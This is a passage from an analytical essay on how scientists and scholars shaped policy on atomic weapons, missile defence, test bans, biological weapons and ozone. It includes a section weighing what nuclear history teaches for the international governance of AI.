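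That month Roosevelt and Churchill made a secret agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Churchill later enclosed a copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Its first point was that the suggestion of telling the world, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted". Another copy, *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), provides for the two countries to keep working together after Japan's defeat "for military and commercial purposes" and calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. The agreement was an attempt to keep the weapon in American and British hands, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944).

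The leaders doubted Bohr's loyalty and disliked his aim, so his scientific standing was of little use, even though nobody in these exchanges disputed his physics. In the same month, Bush and another senior science official, James Conant, told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that other countries could catch up within four years. They made a related proposal to share basic science under international inspection. Nobody questioned their loyalty, but their advice did not change policy during the war either.

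Ord argues that telling Stalin about the bomb would have had little downside, since Soviet spies had already penetrated the project. He is much less sure that it would have prevented the Cold War.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Roosevelt reserved policy for a small committee, and in 1941 Bush told scientists on the project not to discuss or suggest it. The Chicago laboratory had no formal way to reach the people making policy, according to the thesis *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, and most of the memoranda written there never got out. One of them, the Jeffries Report of 1944, claimed a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and work for international supervision, according to an article in Inkstick.

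Senior officials understood the danger. On 31 May 1945 Stimson wrote in his diary that the bomb might mean "the doom of civilization" or its perfection. The Interim Committee, which he had set up to advise on the bomb, met that day and concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead in case relations with other powers worsened. *The Manhattan Project* reports that on 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. That day it also concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning.

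The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee decision that it opposed. James Franck and his colleagues in Chicago had formed their group only after Arthur Compton, a physicist who sat with the committee, told the laboratory what the committee had concluded. They argued largely from the American national interest. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) quotes their warning that an attack would lose the country support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement on control harder to reach. The committee kept to its decision.

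Compton and three fellow physicists, who told the committee that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, also recommended that the United States tell Russia, France and China of its progress before using the bomb and invite suggestions for cooperation. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman avoided telling the Soviet Union clearly about the project. Officials thus acted in line with the advice that agreed with a decision they had already made, but largely disregarded the advice to inform a rival.

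On 17 July Szilard and 69 others at the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and still refused them. They also asked him to consider the arms race that might follow. Ord writes that the petition never reached Truman and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, fired many of the signatories. Before the bombing of Hiroshima, Truman did issue a declaration calling on Japan to surrender, but it did not mention a new kind of weapon.

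Szilard had already appealed to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes told him that the bomb had cost $2 billion and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. If so, a domestic political incentive reinforced the strategic one. But Szilard had lost the argument, which may have affected how he told the story.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

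Once the bomb was public knowledge, physicists could lobby openly. In October 1945 Congress received the May–Johnson Bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Bush, Conant and Robert Oppenheimer supported it, but most of the younger and less prominent scientists did not. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to give interviews and talk to politicians. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control.

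The campaign nearly failed in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets. Public opinion swung towards the military, and Truman stopped supporting civilian control. Even so, the Atomic Energy Act that became law in August created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The campaign was the physicists' most successful attempt to restrain the military use of atomic energy.

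The campaign for civilian control was easier than the scientists' other campaigns for several reasons. Liberals in Congress already preferred civilian oversight, so the scientists were mostly helping allies, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. The United States also kept its bombs under either bill, and civilian control required no concession to a rival. Many scientists also had their own interest in it because they resented the army's security rules.

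The scientists still faced secrecy under the new act, which made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the start. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the FBI and a congressional committee then pursued the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had led the lobbying, with leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. Officials often denied the accused scientists' lawyers the information they needed, citing national security.

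Winning civilian control of atomic energy at home also took up scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judged that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into that campaign than into studying their government's plans for international control.

### From the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a State Department committee on international control, partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Its chairmen were Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Few of the people working on the plan knew any nuclear physics, so Oppenheimer taught it to them and then led the drafting.

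The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspecting national plants would not be enough. It proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could run civilian power stations on fuel the agency supplied. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases.

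Oppenheimer's expertise made this scheme possible but also introduced an error. The plan relied on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to run a power station but be very hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists, and Groves, soon objected that this was impractical, and they turned out to be right.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and let him change it. Baruch removed the veto that permanent members of the Security Council would have had over punishments. He also required a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, before the United States revealed anything comparable. His version of the plan gave mining and refining to private companies instead of the international agency.

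Zaidi and Dafoe suggest three likely motives: Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, he wanted to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and he may have wanted to preserve the independence of private industry. A plan that physicists had drafted thus acquired terms that suited American power and business while it was being worded, when the physicists had no way to stop the change.

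The Soviet Union replied that all atomic bombs should be destroyed within three months of a treaty and that the veto should stay. In December 1946 ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone took as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that international control would almost certainly have failed even on the original report's terms. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Moscow would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to its survival. If they are right, the scientists greatly influenced what the United States proposed but had almost no influence on whether the two countries reached an agreement.

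Within a year of Hiroshima, a plan to put the atomic bomb under international ownership had become the basis of American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win wide but fragile support when a technology is frightening enough. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, and expected to blame Moscow when the talks failed. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations.

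American leaders also worried less about an arms race than the physicists did. Groves usually told them that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Most experts thought it would take four or five, according to Stanford University Press's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and secrecy rules made it hard for scientists to challenge him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

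### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

That test started an argument over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Act had given physicists a formal channel for advice, which the Chicago group had lacked in 1945. Through the General Advisory Committee, scientists and engineers advised the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant and Fermi were members.

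In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, and because its explosive power would have no limit, it would mainly threaten civilians. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce it outright. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other countries to make the same pledge, which is close to the reasoning of an assurance game. The report also recommended more work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield.

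A majority of the commissioners agreed with the committee, but military leaders wanted the hydrogen bomb. So did the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, and Senator McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later.

| Attempt | What the physicists asked | Who heard it | What happened | Whose interest it served |
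|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1939 | Stop publishing on fission | Other physicists and journal editors | Partial silence, after Joliot-Curie had published | Countries threatened by Germany |
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | Pay attention to uranium research | Roosevelt | A small committee; full commitment came later | American security |
| Bohr's meetings, 1944 | Tell the Soviet Union and negotiate control | Churchill and Roosevelt | Refusal, and enquiries into Bohr | All countries at risk from an arms race |
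| Franck Report, 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb before any use on Japan | The Interim Committee | No change | Japanese civilians, and American security in the long run |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Give Japan full terms before any use | Probably not Truman | No change | The same |
| Campaign for civilian control, 1945–46 | Keep the military from running atomic energy | Congress and the public | A civilian commission, with strict secrecy | Scientists and civilian officials |
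| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Put dangerous activities under an international owner | State Department, Truman and Baruch | Baruch rewrote it; no agreement followed | All countries, if they complied |
| Advice on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Do not make an all-out effort to build it | Atomic Energy Commission and Truman | Truman went ahead | Civilians everywhere, and both powers if both refrained |

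### Whether only decision-makers count

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the efforts of Szilard and Bohr that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (report reviewed in Langosco, 2022, *Linkpost*). Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, but they failed to prevent either the bomb's use on Japan or an arms race. In their view, understanding how governments work improves an adviser's odds, but the adviser still depends on whoever holds power.

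The physicists' access to the president was fragile. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, Szilard had a memorandum ready for him and knew nobody close to Truman. The hydrogen bomb decision is probably better evidence for Burja and Lerangis's argument. The General Advisory Committee had a legal right to be heard and the support of most commissioners, but Truman overruled it within months.

Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. There are at least three reasons to be cautious about the stronger claim.

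Any general conclusion from these attempts to shape atomic policy rests on a single case, because most of them involved the same few physicists, the same war and the same rivalry with Moscow. Eight failures would therefore not be eight independent tests. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is close to one observation, since a single large shock could have changed the outcome.

The physicists were also giving advice outside their recognised field. Generals had little reason to treat them as authorities on how to end a war. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) reproduces the text in which the four who advised the Interim Committee said they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems. This lack of recognised expertise explains the failures of 1945 fairly well. It explains less well why officials trusted Groves over physicists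 on how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, which was largely a technical question.

An adviser can lose every argument and still have influence later. Arms-control scholars of the late 1950s, many of whom had the official connections Szilard lacked, revived some of his ideas. This would count as conceptual use, which a study of decisions made between 1939 and 1949 would miss.

Officials could also fail to shape policy. In September 1945 Stimson proposed to the cabinet a pact with the Soviet Union on atomic weapons. His memorandum was so unclear that some of those present thought he wanted to give the bomb away, and he retired soon afterwards. Byrnes took up a version of international control that December, but he had excluded powerful members of Congress, who then undermined him. Groves had no formal authority over foreign policy, but he shaped what Truman believed about the Soviet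 programme. He controlled the secrets, and his advice supported what many officials wanted to do.

### What case history can establish

These histories are most reliable on the order of events. The Franck Report, for example, came too late to shape the original decision. Documents can also show who had access. Bush's memorandum is better evidence of Bohr's effect on Roosevelt than Bohr's own impression, because Bush wrote it for government use and had no reason to flatter or belittle Bohr's campaign.

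Stated reasons are less reliable. Baruch gave strategic grounds for a plan that also gratified his vanity, and Truman justified the bombings publicly only after they had happened. Truman may not even have decided to drop the bomb. A 2025 article by the historian Alex Wellerstein, listed in Wellerstein (2026), argues that Truman never ordered the bombs' use, though he did order the bombings to stop. If that is right, Szilard addressed his petition to a man who was not actively deciding whether to use the bomb.

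None of these papers can show what governments would have done without the physicists, though comparing countries helps a little. In April 1939 German officials were already discussing fission in secret, Japan launched a study of a fission weapon, and British physicists urged their government to secure uranium. Soviet physicists alerted Moscow a few weeks after Einstein signed his letter. With so many scientists raising the same possibility, someone would probably have told Roosevelt within a year or so if Szilard had not. No such comparison exists for Bohr or the General Advisory Committee. In 1944 no government outside the American and British partnership was close to having a bomb. In 1949 only the Soviet Union was weighing the same choice, and Stalin's advisers could not safely organise against him.

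## Arms-control scholarship, from the test ban to the ABM Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left most of their territory open to each other's nuclear missiles. It allowed each country only two sites for interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming warheads, and two years later the two countries reduced this to one. American scholars had argued since the early 1960s that such defences could make a nuclear war more likely. The treaty put much of what they recommended into effect, whereas the atomic scientists of the 1940s never obtained an agreement with Moscow.

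### How a defence can make war more likely

Suppose two rival countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads. If its rival attacks first with all its missiles, 850 warheads still get through. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 90% of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and the defence can stop them all.

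The defence therefore helps a country most if it strikes first. In a crisis, this gives the defended country a reason to do so and its rival a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. The rival can also respond in peacetime by building more missiles. To land 100 warheads after a first strike, it would need 250 surviving missiles, or 2,500 in total if the strike still destroyed 90% of them. On these invented numbers, a defence against 150 warheads would lead the rival to build 1,500 more missiles. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani calls the claims about crises and missile building, taken together, the strategic stability argument.

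American scientists often added that the defences would not work. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, reports that in 1964 they told Soviet colleagues that ABM systems would fail against a determined adversary and would also stimulate an arms race, and proposed a treaty. A defence that would fail does not threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, but it could still stimulate an arms race if that side's planners were unsure and prepared for one that worked. But a government might give up a weapon because it is dangerous or because it is useless, and only the first reason depends on the scholars' theory.

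### From RAND to the White House

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, attributed the ABM Treaty largely to a network of American experts, an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He argued that leaders could not learn from experience how a nuclear war might begin, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders therefore relied on abstract models from people with a scientific reputation.

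Experts first had to develop the idea of arms control. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and, in a later report, missiles. Economists such as Thomas Schelling, who moved to Harvard, used game theory to study how two enemies might both gain by making a surprise attack less attractive. Physicists also took part, many of whom had worked in wartime laboratories, including one at MIT. In 1961 members of these groups published several books that established arms control as a field.

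Arms-control scholars disagreed about why countries arm. Some thought weapons were a symptom of clashing national interests, while others thought the weapons themselves caused much of the tension. Adler counts them as one community because both groups wanted limited agreements in the near future. Some had also changed their minds about defence. In the early 1950s a study by physicists, many of them recruited from MIT, had concluded that the United States could defend itself against Soviet bombers and should start promptly.

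The American government then had to adopt the idea. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House through a new body, the President's Science Advisory Committee. One member, Jerome Wiesner of MIT, had directed the staff of a government study on how to protect the population. The study convinced him that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. In 1961 he became President Kennedy's science adviser. According to Adler, most senior officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces at all.

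In the third stage, American experts passed the idea to Soviet experts, and in the fourth, both governments wrote it into a treaty. Adler credits the community with a coherent agenda for the talks, help with bargaining positions, verification methods, and support in Congress.

Adler's evidence consists mostly of who held which idea, when they published it and what post they held afterwards. His sources include memoirs, histories of RAND and a personal communication from Schelling, who also commented on the article. The people behind these sources knew the events first-hand but had an interest in the conclusion that their ideas mattered. The evidence shows fairly well where American negotiators got their concepts, but less well why the government wanted a treaty, since an official can use a scholar's terms to defend a policy that saves money.

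Adler also argues that the experts' influence explains why the superpowers cooperated through arms control. This is a good point, since two governments that only wanted to save money could have cut many other things. But cost may also explain why they chose to limit defences. Both countries already had offensive missiles and a military that relied on them, while most of the planned defences had not been built.

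### The Pugwash meetings

Arms-control ideas reached Moscow mainly through a series of conferences that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. The conferences brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. Diplomats call such unofficial talks *Track II diplomacy*. Participants cannot commit their governments, but they can discuss proposals that officials cannot, and report back.

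Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* is the fullest study of how networks of scientists, physicians and activists influenced the Soviet government. In a case study, Rani tests each claim in the book's argument about missile defence.

There is good evidence that Americans changed the mind of at least one Soviet scientist. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the argument against missile defences. Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. Most of the persuasion apparently happened in such side meetings and in a smaller Soviet–American study group, which Pugwash had made possible by introducing the participants.

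Reading might have had the same effect. Evangelista found Soviet citizens, some of them scientists, who never attended Pugwash and came to oppose missile defences by reading American publications and reasoning for themselves. But he describes them as unusually independent thinkers. Rani adds that American articles mostly discussed American interests, whereas a visiting physicist could explain over several days why a limit would also suit the Soviet Union. A Soviet listener had more reason to believe this from someone he knew, which is roughly what the theory of cheap talk would predict.

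### Why the treaty might have happened anyway

A historian can also explain nearly all of the ABM Treaty by cost, technical failure, rough nuclear parity and domestic politics. President Johnson, who first proposed talks, was paying for both the Vietnam War and large social programmes. He did not want an expensive race in missile defences, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences alone. A treaty that bound both countries would let him avoid the race without giving up defences unilaterally.

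By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range land-based missiles. Neither country could expect to disarm the other, and neither could afford a defence that would stop a full attack. Two governments in that position can see, without any theory of stability, that they would save money by agreeing not to build defences they don't expect to work.

American politics are the best documented part of this history. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that the Nixon administration was divided over missile defences. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Gerard Smith, accepted the stability argument and wanted to ban or freeze them. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States had an advantage in missile defence because it led in electronics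 and computing. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile-defence system with a dozen sites.

In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of the Safeguard missile-defense system, and the vice president broke the tie. By that autumn Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, and began to promote a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites per country, or fewer, and the Soviet side immediately accepted the principle of low limits.

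Laird and Packard still rejected the scholars' argument about stability. When the Senate seemed willing that summer to pay for defences around missile fields, they wanted to reopen the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed that the United States deploy thousands of interceptors while the Soviet Union kept a single site around Moscow, which even Nixon thought went too far. The two officials had helped to produce the treaty the scholars recommended, but they supported its limits only while Congress was unwilling to pay for more defences.

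The treaty's text also reflects their influence. It allowed testing at agreed ranges and research into new kinds of defence, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Adler lists conditions for withdrawal among the arms-control community's contributions. In Maurer's account, the officials who wanted a ban thought a withdrawal clause was unnecessary, and those who hoped to build defences in the future insisted on it. Scholars may well have thought of such clauses first, but other people put this one in the treaty for other reasons.

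Research may also have contributed to the politics. By the late 1960s experts and the public widely condemned missile defences, and Adler counts persuading Congress among the arms controllers' achievements. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained the weaknesses of such systems in *Scientific American*. If their arguments persuaded even one senator to vote against Safeguard, then "domestic politics", which is supposed to be an alternative to research as an explanation, includes some of the influence of research. But in 1969 many Americans were also tired of military spending, and some had opposed Safeguard's predecessor because it would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Separating these motives would require knowing what individual senators thought before they heard the scientists.

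### What decided the Soviet government

The Soviet side should be a better test, because Soviet leaders did not face a hostile legislature. At a summit in June 1967, Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defences. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The question is why his government accepted very low limits three years later.

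Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists did, and he shows that they had the opportunity. A small group made the decision, including Kosygin, the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and a commission on arms control. Pugwash participants had personal or institutional ties to several of them. The leaders also followed the meetings, and they learned of a disagreement at a 1967 conference, where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting defences and a Soviet military official argued against it. Soviet officials attended a session of the bilateral study group that December.

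Evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leaders is very limited, as Rani notes. Evangelista said in an interview while he was writing the book that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, interview notes, Russian Peace and Democracy). The Soviet government did come to justify limits in terms of strategic stability, in public and in private, which shows that it knew the argument. But it may have used American terms simply because it was talking to Americans.

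Rani considers two readings about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers had all concluded that an effective defence was impossible. Limits would then have deprived the Soviet military of almost nothing, and Brezhnev, who wanted some arms-control success, would have accepted them whether or not he believed that defences were destabilising. In the second, which is Evangelista's, some misplaced optimism about the technology remained, so the leaders would have needed a reason to give up a weapon they thought might work, and the scientists supplied it.

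Soviet assessments of the technology written before April 1970 could show which reading is correct. Reports that the Moscow system had no future would support the first, and plans for a national system that leaders cancelled after hearing the stability argument would support the second. Comparing 1967 with 1970 does not settle the question, because in those three years the Soviet Union reached parity and its leaders also heard the argument repeatedly from American officials. Rani accepts that those officials probably contributed to the leaders' support for limits.

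If the two readings are equally likely, the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most about a half. Rani still treats the treaty as a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, which one commenter on the study found hard to reconcile with even odds. Rani told another reader that bargaining might have led to a treaty without Pugwash, and claimed only that Pugwash, if it had any effect, was needed to make Soviet negotiators enthusiastic about extensive limits. When the same reader worried that Rani had picked the case for its success, Rani replied that a few large successes may account for most of the value of such meetings, so it is worth knowing how large a success can be. That is reasonable for a donor deciding whether to fund similar talks, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

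The conferences may also have influenced Soviet strategy more broadly. During the 1960s, it shifted from striking first when an attack seemed imminent towards ensuring that the country could retaliate. The worry about defences makes much more sense after that change. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences argued for deterrence at one important meeting, and he would have discussed arms control with Pugwash scientists. Rani thinks scientists are much less likely to have decided this larger shift, since much of the impetus came from the military.

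### The test ban, biological weapons and nuclear winter

Research on nuclear fallout influenced policy most by helping to put a test ban on the agenda. After American tests in the Pacific contaminated islanders and a Japanese fishing crew in 1954, scientists measured radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and large protests followed. Knopf (2018) summarises his own research on these protests in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*. He found that Eisenhower was open to arms control but not drawn to a test ban, and that protest at home and abroad made it the priority. Once serious negotiations began, the protesters had little influence over the details.

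Seismologists had more influence on the test ban, because the hardest question was whether one country could detect another's underground explosions. In 1958, Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a monitoring network. An observer at the time, quoted in Adler's notes, wrote that the Western side often expected to convince the Eastern side by logical argument. New data soon suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Washington then wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept.

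The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the dispute by banning tests everywhere except underground, which removed most of the fallout and required no inspectors. Weapons laboratories could continue their work, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Research had identified a danger to public health and shown which limits the two sides could verify, but it did not persuade either government to stop developing weapons. Evangelista's book also covers the Soviet side, and a review in Physics Today, *Unarmed Forces*, praises its detailed account of how Nikita Khrushchev's approach to the ban evolved. According to the review, officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

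The United States gave up biological weapons without an agreement with a rival. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had learned about the weapons programme in 1963 as a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He concluded that the United States was developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. In his view the country did not need another such weapon because it already had nuclear weapons. He organised a petition of scientists, and in 1969 he sent papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons.

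Meselson had excellent access and timing, and the decision matched his advice, but his advice also suited American geopolitical interests. A country with a large nuclear arsenal gains by keeping cheaper weapons of mass destruction rare, whatever its rival does, so this was not even an assurance game. American commanders also had little use for germs that acted slowly and might spread to their own troops, and the administration was under pressure over its use of chemicals in Vietnam. Meselson probably made the renunciation more likely to be complete rather than partial, but it is hard to say by how much, because the government's own science advisers recommended much the same thing.

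Nuclear winter is the most disputed case. In late 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the earth severely. If so, even a country that struck first and suffered no retaliation might starve. Other researchers soon modelled milder cooling, and Sagan's critics accused him of publicising a frightening result before his colleagues had tested it. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible and argued that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile-defence research, an argument that looks like symbolic use of the science.

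Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had been a great stimulus to him to act. A leader's recollection years later is weak evidence of what moved him, and Gorbachev had economic reasons to cut military spending. The American government was also facing the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both countries to stop building nuclear weapons. Knopf, who took part in the movement as a student, credits it with getting the Reagan administration to negotiate earlier than it had intended. Mass protest, a Soviet economic crisis and the new climate theory all came within a few years of each other, and nobody has isolated the theory's effect.

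### Agreements that did not last

The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after joining. Nixon's renunciation of these weapons still stood, but the most important rival of the United States had not followed the American example, despite hopes that it would.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s the Reagan administration challenged its limits with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for much more advanced defences, and argued that the text allowed tests of some of them. Those defences were not ready, so the treaty survived. By the late 1990s many of the treaty's critics thought newer interceptors were ready, and they wanted some to defend against missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush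 announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

The benefits the United States could expect from defences had changed in those thirty years, although the stability argument had not. If American leaders had fully accepted the argument in 1972, it should have restrained their successors more than it did. The withdrawal fits Maurer's interpretation better, since Laird and Packard always saw the treaty as a way to hold back the Soviet Union until American technology improved. Still, a treaty that began as a compromise bound the United States through several changes of president, and it gained unforeseen defenders among supporters of disarmament, who adopted it as a basis for cutting offensive weapons.

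The treaty did not stop the arms race either. Both countries put more warheads on each missile during the 1970s, although neither faced a nationwide missile defence. Rani concludes that missile defence turned out to be something of a side issue. Even proof that research produced the ABM Treaty would not show that the treaty made anyone safer.

### How well the comparison carries over to AI

Writers on AI governance often cite this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and sorts them by the problem they address.

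| Problem area | Nuclear material the works use | Typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Secrecy before 1945; plans for international control | Radical proposals can win serious attention for a short time |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races, non-proliferation | Rivals may restrain each other if each can sabotage the other's AI projects |
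| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); arms-control treaties | Monitor physical inputs such as chips, because software is hard to inspect |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power plants, liability law, accident reporting | Make developers show that risks stay below a set level |

Critics of the analogy object first that AI is a general-purpose technology. A government that gives up interceptors loses only missile defence, while limits on AI could also affect medicine, commerce and scientific research. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments were the only customers for missile defences. Contractors lost some orders because of the 1972 limits, but no product with millions of users was threatened. Commercial incentives, which were minor in the ABM case, are therefore one of the main obstacles to limiting AI.

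AI models are also harder to detect than missile defences. Missile defences needed large radars and launch sites, which the treaty could define by features such as a radar's power, while a model is software that its owner can copy and hide. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose monitoring advanced chips instead, by analogy with uranium. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification, thinks this could make the problem manageable if governments prepare the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips, but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that hardware controls may achieve much less once someone releases a trained model.

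These differences are smaller than they look in some respects. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out that there was never a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. Governments negotiated that line, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. They adopted the safeguards that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. She also describes Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA as partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended the agency to the US Senate as a precedent for AI in May 2023. If Röhrlich is right about the agency's origins, a developer could praise that model while hoping for growth as much as restraint.

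Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Concepts from nuclear scholarship, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe how AI differs. People can also learn from it why a policy that worked for uranium may fail for software. And it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership.

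Hatz's second point is the most convincing, though such a lesson depends largely on knowledge of AI. Someone who understands how easily people copy software can see that inspectors would struggle with it, even without knowing the history of the IAEA. The third resembles conceptual use and has the same weakness, because one could say that almost any old proposal widens the imagination. Her method also favours her conclusion. She included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so she left out writers who looked at the comparison briefly and rejected it. She reviews what scholars do with nuclear history and does not try to measure whether officials have acted on any of it.

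Hatz also reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean for AI. American scholars had worked out such an idea for missiles by about 1961, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty reflecting it only in 1972, once the Soviet arsenal was as large as the American one.

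## Research against industries: ozone, tobacco, fossil fuels and genetic engineering

Few companies stood to lose much from the ABM Treaty. Research meets more resistance when it shows that a product firms already sell to millions of people is dangerous, as it did with ozone-depleting chemicals, cigarettes and fossil fuels. Genetic engineering is a useful comparison because its researchers called for restraint before there was a large industry to object.

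### The ozone warning and the spray-can ban

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are stable and non-toxic, in refrigerators and later mainly as propellants in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, and a 1971 estimate was that a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

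This was a prediction, since nobody had yet measured any loss. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told senators the theory was "purely speculative". Companies argued that waiting a year for more research would do no harm, and they could use the same argument each year to extend the delay.

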